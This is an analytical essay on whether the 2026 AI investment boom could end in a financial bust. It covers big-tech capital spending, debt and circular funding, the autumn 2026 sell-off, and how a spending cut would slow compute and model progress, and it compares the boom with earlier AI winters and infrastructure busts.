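Until 2026 the four large companies could easily pay for their data centres from older businesses such as advertising, shopping and office software. In the first nine months of 2025 their operations brought in $401.7 billion and they spent $257.4 billion on buildings and equipment. In the same months of 2026 their operations brought in $498 billion and they spent $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Fitzgerald gives a higher total for 2026, over $515 billion, perhaps because he counts more leased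 equipment. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion a year earlier.

AI could also weaken search advertising, which helps pay for it. Alphabet's managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links. The damage looks small so far, because Google's advertising revenue grew 10.6% in the third quarter, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

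The companies have little cash to spare, so they have turned to investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

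Borrowing has become more expensive for everyone. The American government paid about 5.05% on ten-year debt at the start of December (Newsit, *Wall Street*, 2026), and companies pay more than that.

Some of the money comes from private credit, which means loans and leases from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. SpaceX, for example, agreed to a $40 billion deal with Apollo, a large investment firm, to lease AI chips and servers. A lease lets a company use equipment without paying for it upfront, but the company owes rent even if its customers leave. Private lenders also publish less about their loans than companies that sell bonds, so outsiders find it harder to see who would bear the losses.

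### Chip makers that fund their customers

Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, two "neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. It also took part, along with Cisco and the chip maker AMD, in a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up that had no product at the time. Nvidia, AMD and another chip maker, Broadcom, are backing Meta's $95 billion sale. Meta is one of the world's richest companies, so even strong buyers now seem to need help from their suppliers.

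These deals resemble the loans that Lucent and Nortel made to telecoms carriers, except that Nvidia receives shares instead of a promise of repayment. When a neocloud buys chips with Nvidia's money, the sale is sound if people rent the chips, but if nobody does, Nvidia has in effect swapped them for shares that may be worthless.

Selling shares is safer for a neocloud than borrowing, since it owes no interest on the money and can't go bankrupt by failing to repay it. But neoclouds have also borrowed from other lenders. It is unclear what proportion of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers it has helped to fund, and that proportion matters more than the size of any single deal.

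Cloud companies have a similar arrangement with AI developers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, whose $895.4 billion of commitments include large contracts with both. Some of their cloud revenue is therefore money that they or other investors first put into Anthropic.

### Does revenue cover the cost?

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue equals 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, counting both what owners spend and what they set aside. The ratio was far lower for most telecom carriers in 2000 and most new railways in 1848.

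They also estimate that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. That growth would raise revenue to 2.7 times its current level. If "cover" means that revenue just equals cost, the estimate implies that yearly cost will rise to almost four times today's level. Revenue growth of 40% a year would then cover only about 73% of that cost.

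In the third quarter, revenue grew 103% from a year earlier at Google's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon's AWS. These figures include a lot of ordinary computing, so the three companies' AI revenue probably grew faster. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each grew by nearly 50% in a single quarter.

The 143% ratio depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Suppose chips make up $60 of every $100 of yearly cost when their price is spread over six years. If they are worth using for only three, the chip cost doubles to $120 and the total rises to $160, so $143 of revenue would cover only 89% of the total.

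The ratio is also an average, and returns can differ greatly between a data centre that Microsoft fills with its own customers and one that a neocloud built on borrowed money. Because the ratio measures what infrastructure earns, it presumably counts OpenAI's payments for computing in full, whether the money came from subscribers or from investors. OpenAI expects to take in about $35 billion in 2026 and spend $45 billion more than that, so investors and lenders fund more than half of its roughly $80 billion in spending.

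Warren and Gildea note that owners could respond to weak revenue by cancelling orders for chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered. This would cut their costs but pass much of the loss to the chip makers.

### The fall of October and November

The Nasdaq Composite index reached a record on 6 October 2026. Chip shares had already peaked in June, and higher American interest rates had made investors nervous about companies with large debts. When the four big companies reported their third-quarter results, investors focused on the negative cash flows, and the companies together lost almost $900 billion of market value. Alphabet's shares fell 13%.

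On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data-centre building. Two days later the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which follows the 30 largest chip companies, fell as much as 11.2%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors also worried that month about suppliers and customers funding one another, and about a leadership crisis at Nvidia, which lost and then rehired its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

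By 25 November the chip index was more than 43% below its June record, and the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest Nasdaq companies, had briefly fallen 20% from its October high (CNA (2026)). The fall in chip shares is larger than the 40% that Greenwood, Shleifer and You count as a crash. Dell's shares fell even though it had just raised its forecasts for the third time that year. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* attributes the fall to worry about the cost of building AI.

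The strain is clearest in CoreWeave's bonds. The yield on those due in 2031 rose to almost 18%, because their price fell and new buyers receive the same interest payments for less money. CoreWeave still pays the original interest on these bonds, but any new loan would probably cost it close to the higher rate. At 18%, borrowing $10 billion to build a data centre would cost $1.8 billion a year, before the cost of power, staff and replacing worn-out chips. The cost of insuring against a default also reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave.

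Share prices then recovered quickly. By 1 December Nvidia's loss since the October peak had narrowed to about 34%. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,800.05 (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)), almost 7% higher than at the start of the year. Anthropic's shares, which the company had sold at $83, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $110.76 on 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

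The recovery has not been steady. On 2 December the Nasdaq-100 fell while the Dow Jones index of older, more varied companies rose (*Wall Street Schluss* (2026)). EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Nasdaq Composite was down nearly 2% during trading and Nvidia was down 7.36%. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates at its meeting on 8–9 December.

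A financial bust, as defined here, requires a steep fall in both funding and share prices. Share prices have fallen steeply for chip makers and neoclouds, but funding has held up for the strongest companies. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the middle of the sell-off, in the largest initial public offering on record, and Amazon set out to borrow $13 billion a few days after the low. But OpenAI has scaled back its latest funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. This looks like a bust in part of the industry, and it could still spread.

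### Limits on data-centre building

Investors had mostly worried that companies would build too much, but the November elections made them worry that voters would stop companies from building enough. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Ives estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never be built, and that up to 20% could face much longer approvals. He was most concerned about Texas.

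Companies may build abroad instead. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said every large operator was now considering sites outside the United States. Moving abroad takes time, and UBS and Ives gave their estimates within days of the vote, before anyone could know which limits would become law.

The limits could even help the owners of existing data centres, because scarce permits would mean less new capacity to push down prices. A railway in 1847 had no such protection against a rival line that Parliament had already approved, and carriers in Washington dug up the same streets one after another. The companies most at risk are neoclouds, whose plans to repay their debts depend on opening new sites, and chip makers, whose sales depend on new building. Both groups' shares fell much further after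 the elections than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

### Real customers or circular money?

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), the economist Servaas Storm argued that the boom must fail. He predicted that revenue would never justify more than $5 trillion of data centres over five years, and that companies would have to borrow enormous sums against chips that may be obsolete within two or three years. He also expected shortages of workers, power connections and equipment to stop them building on time. Finally, he argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, no longer gain much from extra computing power.

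Events have supported Storm's prediction about borrowing. Big technology companies could pay for almost everything themselves in 2025, but a year later three of the four largest were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. He was also right to worry about prices, since OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic.

Storm's claim that the cost of running the models was rising faster than revenue has held up less well. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, while its revenue rose about 1,200%. These figures imply that computing cost about $1.70 per dollar of revenue in the same months of 2025 and less than 60 cents in 2026. The spending figures include the cost of developing new models as well as running existing ones, which makes this a fairly hard test for Anthropic.

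Storm could reply that he exempted specialised tools, including those that write code, from his criticism. Anthropic's success with businesses has come largely from its coding tools. But those tools run on the same general-purpose language models he expected to disappoint, and customers' payments for them help pay for the data centres he called a waste.

Two of his reasons are also in tension, because delays in building data centres make the glut that he expects to push prices down less likely. Both could still happen in turn if a shortage now leads companies to place orders that arrive after demand has slowed, as happened with the carriers.

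The claim that AI revenue is circular is partly true. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter and had operating costs of roughly $38–41 billion, depending on which figure for OpenAI's loss is used. Customers paid for about two-thirds of the two companies' costs, a much larger share than at Pets.com. Investors covered the rest, nearly all of it at OpenAI.

Some customers' money may be circular too. A start-up that spends its investors' money on Claude will stop paying if its own funding ends. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which makes this risk hard to dismiss. The customer base has become much broader since then. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's products in the year to September, and most of them do not depend on venture capital.

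Heavy spending by large firms shows that they expect AI to be worth the price, but it doesn't show that their profits have risen. Large firms also bought expert systems in the 1980s, and many gave up on them after a few years of rewriting rules. AI spending now is larger and includes more repeat business. Disappointed customers would be unlikely to spend nine times as much as the year before, though some of that spending may still be experimental.

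The revenue looks real enough to make today's AI developers quite different from the dot-coms, but it doesn't yet justify what companies plan to build in 2027 and 2028.

### The funders who matter most

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta matter most. If their operations keep bringing in cash at the pace of the first nine months of 2026, they will generate about $660 billion a year. That would cover around nine-tenths of their 2026 capital spending without borrowing, provided they paid no dividends. A refusal by lenders would therefore not be enough to halve their spending, to about $365 billion, unless their managers also decided that AI was no longer worth the money or their older businesses shrank badly.

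Lenders matter much more for growth. Bank of America's 2027 forecast implies about $1 trillion in cash from operations, roughly 50% more than the four companies' current pace, though the forecast may cover more companies. If that extra cash doesn't arrive and bond buyers won't lend the difference, spending would stay near its 2026 level instead of passing $1 trillion.

Without lenders, the neoclouds could not survive long and SpaceX could not build on the scale it plans. The larger companies might take over some of the unfinished sites, but only the best ones. Microsoft is already tightening its oversight of some projects by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale.

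OpenAI depends on its shareholders for funding because it expects to use up $85 billion over 2026 and 2027 and has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and OpenAI shareholder, lost 14% of its value in a single day in November and was down more than 40% for the year. If investors refused OpenAI more money, it would have to cut its orders for computing, which would hurt the companies that have built data centres for it.

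Nvidia's support is harder to value. It invests little compared with what the four big companies spend, but its involvement in a deal makes other lenders more willing to join. If Nvidia stopped investing, neoclouds would probably lose some of those lenders too, and Nvidia would lose sales to the neoclouds.

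## How much a fall in spending would slow AI progress

A cut in AI spending would slow improvement in the best models only indirectly. Companies would buy fewer chips, available compute would grow more slowly, and developers would have less for training and experiments than they had planned. People who compare AI with railways or fibre tend to skip these steps.

### Less spending can still mean more compute

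Next year's compute equals this year's, minus what companies retire, plus what they add. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, adds 100 a year and retires 20. After a year it has 180 units, or 130 if it halves its additions to 50. In the second case, its spending has fallen by half, enough to meet the investment test for an AI winter, but its compute has still grown by 30%.

The developer's compute would shrink only if it cut its additions by more than 80%. A cut of 78%, as deep as the fall in British railway investment after 1847, would leave it with 102 units of compute.

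The growth slows over time, because adding 50 units to 130 is a smaller percentage increase than adding 50 to 100. Better chips counteract this. With the 30% yearly gain in computing power per dollar, half the money buys 65 units in the first year and about 85 in the second. Except where noted, the table assumes that the developer retires a fifth of its compute each year.

| Compute, starting from 100 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
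|---|---|---|---|
| Additions stay at 100 | 180 | 244 | 295 |
| Additions halve to 50 | 130 | 154 | 173 |
| Additions halve, and half the stock retires each year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spending halves, but chips improve by 30% a year | 145 | 201 | 270 |

The real drop in growth would be sharper than in this example, because AI compute has been growing much faster than 80% a year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold growth, chips added in the last twelve months make up about 60% of the compute in service. If spending then halved, the next year's better chips would add about 39% to the existing stock. After retirements, the world's stock would grow by about a third that year instead of by 150%.

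### How long chips stay useful

Estimates of how long a chip lasts range from one to nine years. Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. It relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who thinks heat and electrical stress wear out heavily used chips within three years.

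Cloud companies' own records suggest that chips last longer. The blogger Goedecke notes that Google claims to run eight-year-old chips of its own design at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Ornncompute's *On GPU Depreciation* infers from Microsoft's retirement dates that the company kept older Nvidia chips for seven to nine years. These are company claims, but they seem better evidence on physical wear than one anonymous estimate.

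However, a chip that still works may not be worth running. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run trained models four to five times faster than the H100 chips they replaced. They also do more work per watt, so an owner short of electricity earns more by giving it to the newer chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) concludes that old chips will find buyers, but at prices too low to justify depreciating them over five or six years. Fortune (2025) reported the investor Michael Burry's estimate that big technology companies would understate depreciation on their chips by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Analysts at Alpine Macro replied that better software also speeds up old chips.

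If spending slumped, companies would probably keep their chips longer, because fewer new chips would need the same power. Hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and owners don't scrap old chips that they can rent out at rising prices. But if demand fell along with spending, rents could drop below the cost of the electricity needed to run the chips.

Experts quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (CNN, 2025) said that chips are useful for training large models for 18 months to three years, then for lighter work for several more years. A company that stopped buying chips would therefore lose its best training equipment well before it lost the ability to serve customers.

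A cut in spending on AI chips could take more than two years to reduce total compute, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are young. If additions had grown 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasted three years, only about 10% of the stock would retire in the first year of a slump. The largest batch, from the last year of the boom, would retire in the third. With additions at half their peak, compute would rise from 100 to 128 over two years, then fall to 96 in the third. If chips also improved by 30% a year, compute would instead reach about 166 by the third year.

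### From compute to longer tasks

The next step is from compute to what the models can do. Whitfill and colleagues, whose model ties the time horizon to compute, start with two equations:

- Y = F(A × C)
- rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is the compute used to train a model, and E is the compute used for experiments. A measures how efficiently algorithms use training compute. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

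If experiments grow at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of all research compute, the equations reduce to:

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here s is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms unchanged. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if s was constant. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute. Whitfill's team estimate s at about 0.45 and cite 0.95 for λ/β, which together imply that the time horizon's growth rate is about 0.9 times that of compute.

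They tested whether s is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, over a range of about four orders of magnitude. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for the larger Llama models having been trained on the same text as the smaller ones.

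The test is modest because it covers only two families and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The curve also flattened somewhat at the top, which would mean each extra unit of compute adds less as models grow.

Whitfill's team based its forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. Models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability on them seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers are further from reaching them when the slowdown begins. When the researchers allowed for the flattening, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

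The forecast's baseline is a time horizon that doubles every seven months. If the horizon has recently doubled faster, these delays would be shorter, and developers may reach a one-month horizon before compute growth slows.

### What halving spending does to the doubling time

The model measures growth in doublings. Compute that grows 80% a year doubles every 14 months, and compute that grows 30% a year doubles every 32 months, about 2.2 times as long. In the example, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would therefore double about every nine months. A plateau begins at a doubling time of eight months, so halving spending would be barely enough to cause one.

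If additions stayed at 50 units, the doubling time would lengthen to about 14 months in the second year and 20 in the third. With better chips, the doubling time would be about six months in the first year and just under eight in the third, which narrowly counts as continued progress. The slowdown is worse with Epoch AI's actual growth rates, since a fall from 150% a year to about a third would lengthen the doubling time from four months to about 13.

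These figures assume that all progress depends on compute, and recent experience casts some doubt on that. If each doubling of compute doubled the time horizon, OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth in compute should have doubled the time horizon every six months. If it actually doubled every four months, about a third of the pace came from something else, such as new training methods or AI tools that help researchers. If that third survived a slump, the nine months in the example would shrink to a little over six, and the outcome would be continued progress.

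The extra third might also have been a one-off gain that will soon run out. And the calculation uses OpenAI's total compute, but its research compute probably grew more slowly, because the share that went to research fell in 2025.

Whitfill's team also leave out researchers' labour. When they added it, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That result assumes companies keep hiring at their old pace, which they wouldn't do in a bust.

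### AI that speeds up its own research

The model's most important assumption is that the need to run experiments on chips limits progress, so clever AI researchers cannot make up for missing compute. This assumption rules out a rapid rise in ability from better software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes that compute must prevent such a rise.

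Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. Progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in compute or staff, if:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

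They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Capability rises by about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The condition is therefore met when one index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

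The observed figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which over 16 points is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham's team think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency covers only the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year over the whole training process. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which AI would already have passed. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year lately, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's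 authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several measures suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. In Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 Claude models. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries result.

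When METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human experts kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. Researchers have found that it is about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs and about 1.5-fold in small ones. If new algorithms help mainly in larger runs, a freeze in compute would eventually freeze progress as well. Cunningham's team reply, reasonably, that researchers with ever more compute had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on less, and might find some if they had to.

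Feedback below the threshold still speeds up research, but progress would fade if compute and staff stopped growing. The closer the feedback was to the threshold, the more slowly progress would fade. AI-assisted research could therefore soften a slump with much weaker feedback than it would need to prevent one.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. A bust would weaken that loop directly. Investors still pay for more than half of OpenAI's costs, and they can lose confidence while its models are improving.

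### Research or customers first

AI companies draw on the same stock of compute for research and for serving customers, but the model counts only research compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

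A firm short of money would probably cut research first, because serving customers brings in revenue now, while research might do so next year, if ever. Suppose the developer in the example had split its 100 units of compute evenly between research and customers, and then grew to 130 units. If customers' use rose by 60%, serving them would take 80 units. That would leave 50 for research, the same as before, even though total compute had grown by 30%.

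About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model, and only about 10% went to final training runs. A developer could therefore hide a spending cut for a while by releasing larger models on schedule while dropping the experiments that the next generation depended on. Nortel did something similar when it protected its total research budget better than its work on future technologies.

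Competition gives developers a reason not to cut research to protect revenue. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, so a developer whose models fell behind could lose that revenue anyway. Serving customers with less compute would also free compute for research. Capacity for agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the same page reports that demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply in May 2026, so customers may have used the compute this saved.

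Developers with rich parent companies, such as Google DeepMind, are the most likely to protect research. A developer that relies on investors would have less choice about cutting it, because research is the part of its budget that revenue from customers doesn't yet cover.

### A slowdown without a bust

Progress could slow even if spending does not fall. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the chips used to train leading models, from about 24,000 A100s for GPT-4 in 2022 to about 100,000 H100s for the leading models of 2024, and the 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have in 2026. Raw computing power rose about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

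Nesov estimates that keeping up that pace would require a training system costing $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, so he doubts that budgets can keep rising. Once they stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute then takes 3.7 times as long to double, and repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth he expects from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. In Whitfill's model, this slowdown lengthens a four-month doubling time to about 15 months, which would clearly count as a plateau.

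One reply to Nesov argued that chip production would keep expanding and that Nvidia would have to accept lower profit margins, so compute would still grow about 1.56-fold a year, which is still a plateau. Nesov answered that removing the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. His 2025 doubt that training models to reason would scale has held up less well, given the 16-point rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

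Long building times would delay the start of a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre or power plant costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years to build. Sites already under construction would keep adding compute after a bust, much as railways kept opening lines for years after 1847. Developers could also raise their training compute about fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. But long building times would also delay a recovery, because sites ordered after investors returned would take years to open.

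In August 2026, before the autumn fall in share prices, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded that money was not the immediate obstacle, based on Anthropic's success in paying for its data centres. Anthropic's later share sale supports that conclusion, but CoreWeave's borrowing costs do not.

AI progress may not slow until some time after growth in compute does. Whitfill's team expect their model to adjust within months while compute is growing quickly. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped all growth in compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because they would learn to use what they had more carefully. If so, a sharp cut in 2027 would not clearly slow improvement in the best models until 2029 or 2030.

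## What each precedent predicts

The table compares AI at the end of 2026 with five earlier downturns. The railway row covers the British mania of the 1840s. The American railroad bust of the 1870s was similar, except that construction fell sooner.

| Episode | Who paid | Revenue at the peak | What stopped the money | What lasted | Money afterwards | Use afterwards | Technical progress afterwards |
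|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 1970s | DARPA and Britain's Science Research Council | Almost none | Pressure for military results; the Lighthill report | Researchers, papers, programs such as Mycin | DARPA's basic computing research fell by about a third; Britain probably lost more | Hardly any to lose | Slowed in speech and robotics, continued elsewhere |
| AI, late 1980s | Large firms, venture investors, DARPA | Probably well under $1 billion a year | Costly upkeep, brittle systems, cheaper ordinary computers | Rule processing inside other software | Private investment fell steeply; federal money levelled off | Old systems kept running, with few prominent new ones | Expert systems stalled; speech recognition improved |
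| British railways, 1840s | Shareholders, in instalments | £8.4 million in 1847 | Poor returns, scarce credit | Track, tunnels, land | Investment fell 78% in five years | Revenue rose every year to 1857 | No clear slowdown |
| American electricity, 1930s | Buyers of shares and bonds, often through holding companies | Bills for 92 billion kWh in 1929 | The Depression, failed holding companies, spare capacity | Power stations, for 30 years or more | Capital spending fell by more than 80% | Output fell 14%, then recovered by 1935 | Fuel savings slowed by half or more; generator size stalled |
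| Telecoms, 2000s | Lenders, shareholders, equipment makers | $292.8 billion at American carriers in 2000 | Carriers could not refinance their debts | Fibre, much of it unused | American carriers' capital spending fell 52% in three years | World internet traffic grew 17-fold in four years | Fibre speed records stalled for about five years |
| AI in 2026 | Four large technology companies, plus lenders and shareholders | About $27 billion a quarter at Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing yet, though chip shares and neocloud bonds have fallen | Models and buildings; chips for some years | Still rising | Still rising | Still fast |

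### Money

The recorded funding cuts were deeper in the infrastructure busts than in the AI winters, though people remember the winters for their cuts. Yearly investment fell by 52% at American telecoms carriers and by 78% or more in the three older busts, so all four pass the 50% investment test for a winter. EconoFact, which also considers canals, finds that infrastructure booms have often ended in "a broad bust with a collapse in investment".

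The AI winters pass the test less clearly. DARPA's cut to basic research in the 1970s was too small to pass. Britain's AI laboratories and the Lisp machine makers probably lost more than half of their funding, but reliable totals are missing. A forecaster who defined a winter by investment alone would count every infrastructure bust in the table and might have to leave out the 1970s winter.

A 50% fall is also less drastic after a steep rise. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta halved their capital spending from its 2026 level, they would be spending at roughly the same rate as in the first nine months of 2025. Chip makers would suffer badly, but AI developers would still be adding compute about as fast, measured in dollars, as a year ago.

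Share prices could fall even further without harming customers. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), Anthropic was worth roughly $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Amazon's customers kept buying from it while its shares collapsed after 2000.

### Use

The two classes of precedent differ more in what happened to use. After the infrastructure busts, use kept growing or soon recovered. The 1970s provide no evidence on this because AI had so few users, and in the late 1980s use of AI stagnated more than it collapsed.

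AI in 2026 looks more like a railway than an expert system. Firms that bought expert systems had to employ people to rewrite the rules, whereas firms that pay for Claude leave most of that work to Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue more than covers its computing costs, so it could probably keep serving customers if investors left, much as a bankrupt railway could still pay for fuel and wages. OpenAI would find this harder and might have to raise its prices.

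Carlos Fenollosa (2025) similarly argues in *The end of the winters* that earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless models, while today's would remain valuable for decades even if they never improved. Some of the models he lists, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, can be downloaded, so users would still have them if the developer closed. Trained models also don't wear out as railway track does.

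The chips that run AI wear out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* contrasts them with fibre-optic cable, which newcomers bought cheaply after 2000 and used for decades. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton argues there that a glut of three-year-old chips would not help newcomers in the same way, because the technology giants could afford the latest ones. Much of the local power infrastructure built for data centres might also go to waste, although other customers could use some of the power plants and long-distance lines. After a bust, AI could therefore still be plentiful but sold by fewer companies.

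An infrastructure bust would most plausibly cut use by causing a deep recession. The economist Paul Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, thinks a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession and a slow recovery, and that the recession would probably be worse than the one after the dot-com boom. The size of the boom supports his concern. Noahpinion's *AI vs. the railroads* collects estimates of AI investment that run from under 3.63% of American GDP to more than 6%, depending on what is included. Ahamed (2026) puts IT investment at nearly 5% of GDP at the peak of the fibre boom. But even the Depression cut electricity output by only 14%. AI use might fall further, because firms can cancel a subscription more easily than they can do without lighting.

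### Technical progress

Technical progress slowed enough to count as a plateau after two of the four infrastructure busts, those in electricity and telecoms. These are better guides to AI than the railways because their progress, like AI's, depended on orders for new equipment. Technical limits may also explain part of each slowdown.

The AI winters point to a different risk. If language models reached a dead end as expert systems did, progress could slow even if the data centres were full. EconoFact raises the possibility that another wave of innovation will replace language models, as railways replaced canals. That would be bad for the models' developers, but AI as a whole might improve faster.

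### A weighted forecast

The formula for combining classes can be applied to these histories to give a rough estimate of the chance that research and use both collapse. The estimate is illustrative, because each class has very few cases and the weights are a matter of judgement.

Counting both early AI booms as winters, Laplace's rule gives 75%. The infrastructure class has four cases: British railways, American railroads, American electricity and telecoms. None of them had a lasting collapse in both research and use. With no collapses in four cases, the rule gives 1/6, or about 17%. If w is the weight on AI booms, then:

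chance of collapse after a financial bust = w × 75% + (1 − w) × 17%

The last column below multiplies the result by the three-in-four rate at which past building booms ended in a bust.

| Weight on AI booms | Weight on infrastructure booms | Chance of collapse after a bust | Chance of a bust and then a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 23% | 17% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 46% | 34% |

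Moving the weight from 10% to 50% doubles the answer, and other assumptions matter about as much. The next table starts from the middle row, 26%, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Chance of a bust and then a collapse |
|---|---|
| The 1970s cuts don't count as a winter | 20% |
| Electricity in the 1930s counts as a collapse | 34% |
| The chance of a bust is 53%, the rate within two years for industries with steep price rises | 18% |
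| A bust is certain | 34% |
| The bust rate applies only to infrastructure booms | 31% |

The last change corrects a flaw in the formula, which multiplies the 75% for AI booms by the chance of a financial bust. The result is too low because the 75% is already the chance that a boom ends in a winter, whether or not share prices crash first. DARPA, for example, could cut its spending in the 1970s without a financial bust.

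The lowest assumptions (a 10% weight, no winter in the 1970s and a 53% chance of a bust) together give an 11% chance of a collapse, and the highest (a 50% weight, a collapse in electricity and a certain bust) give 54%. Most of these figures have no time limit, so they overstate the chance of a collapse in the late 2020s.

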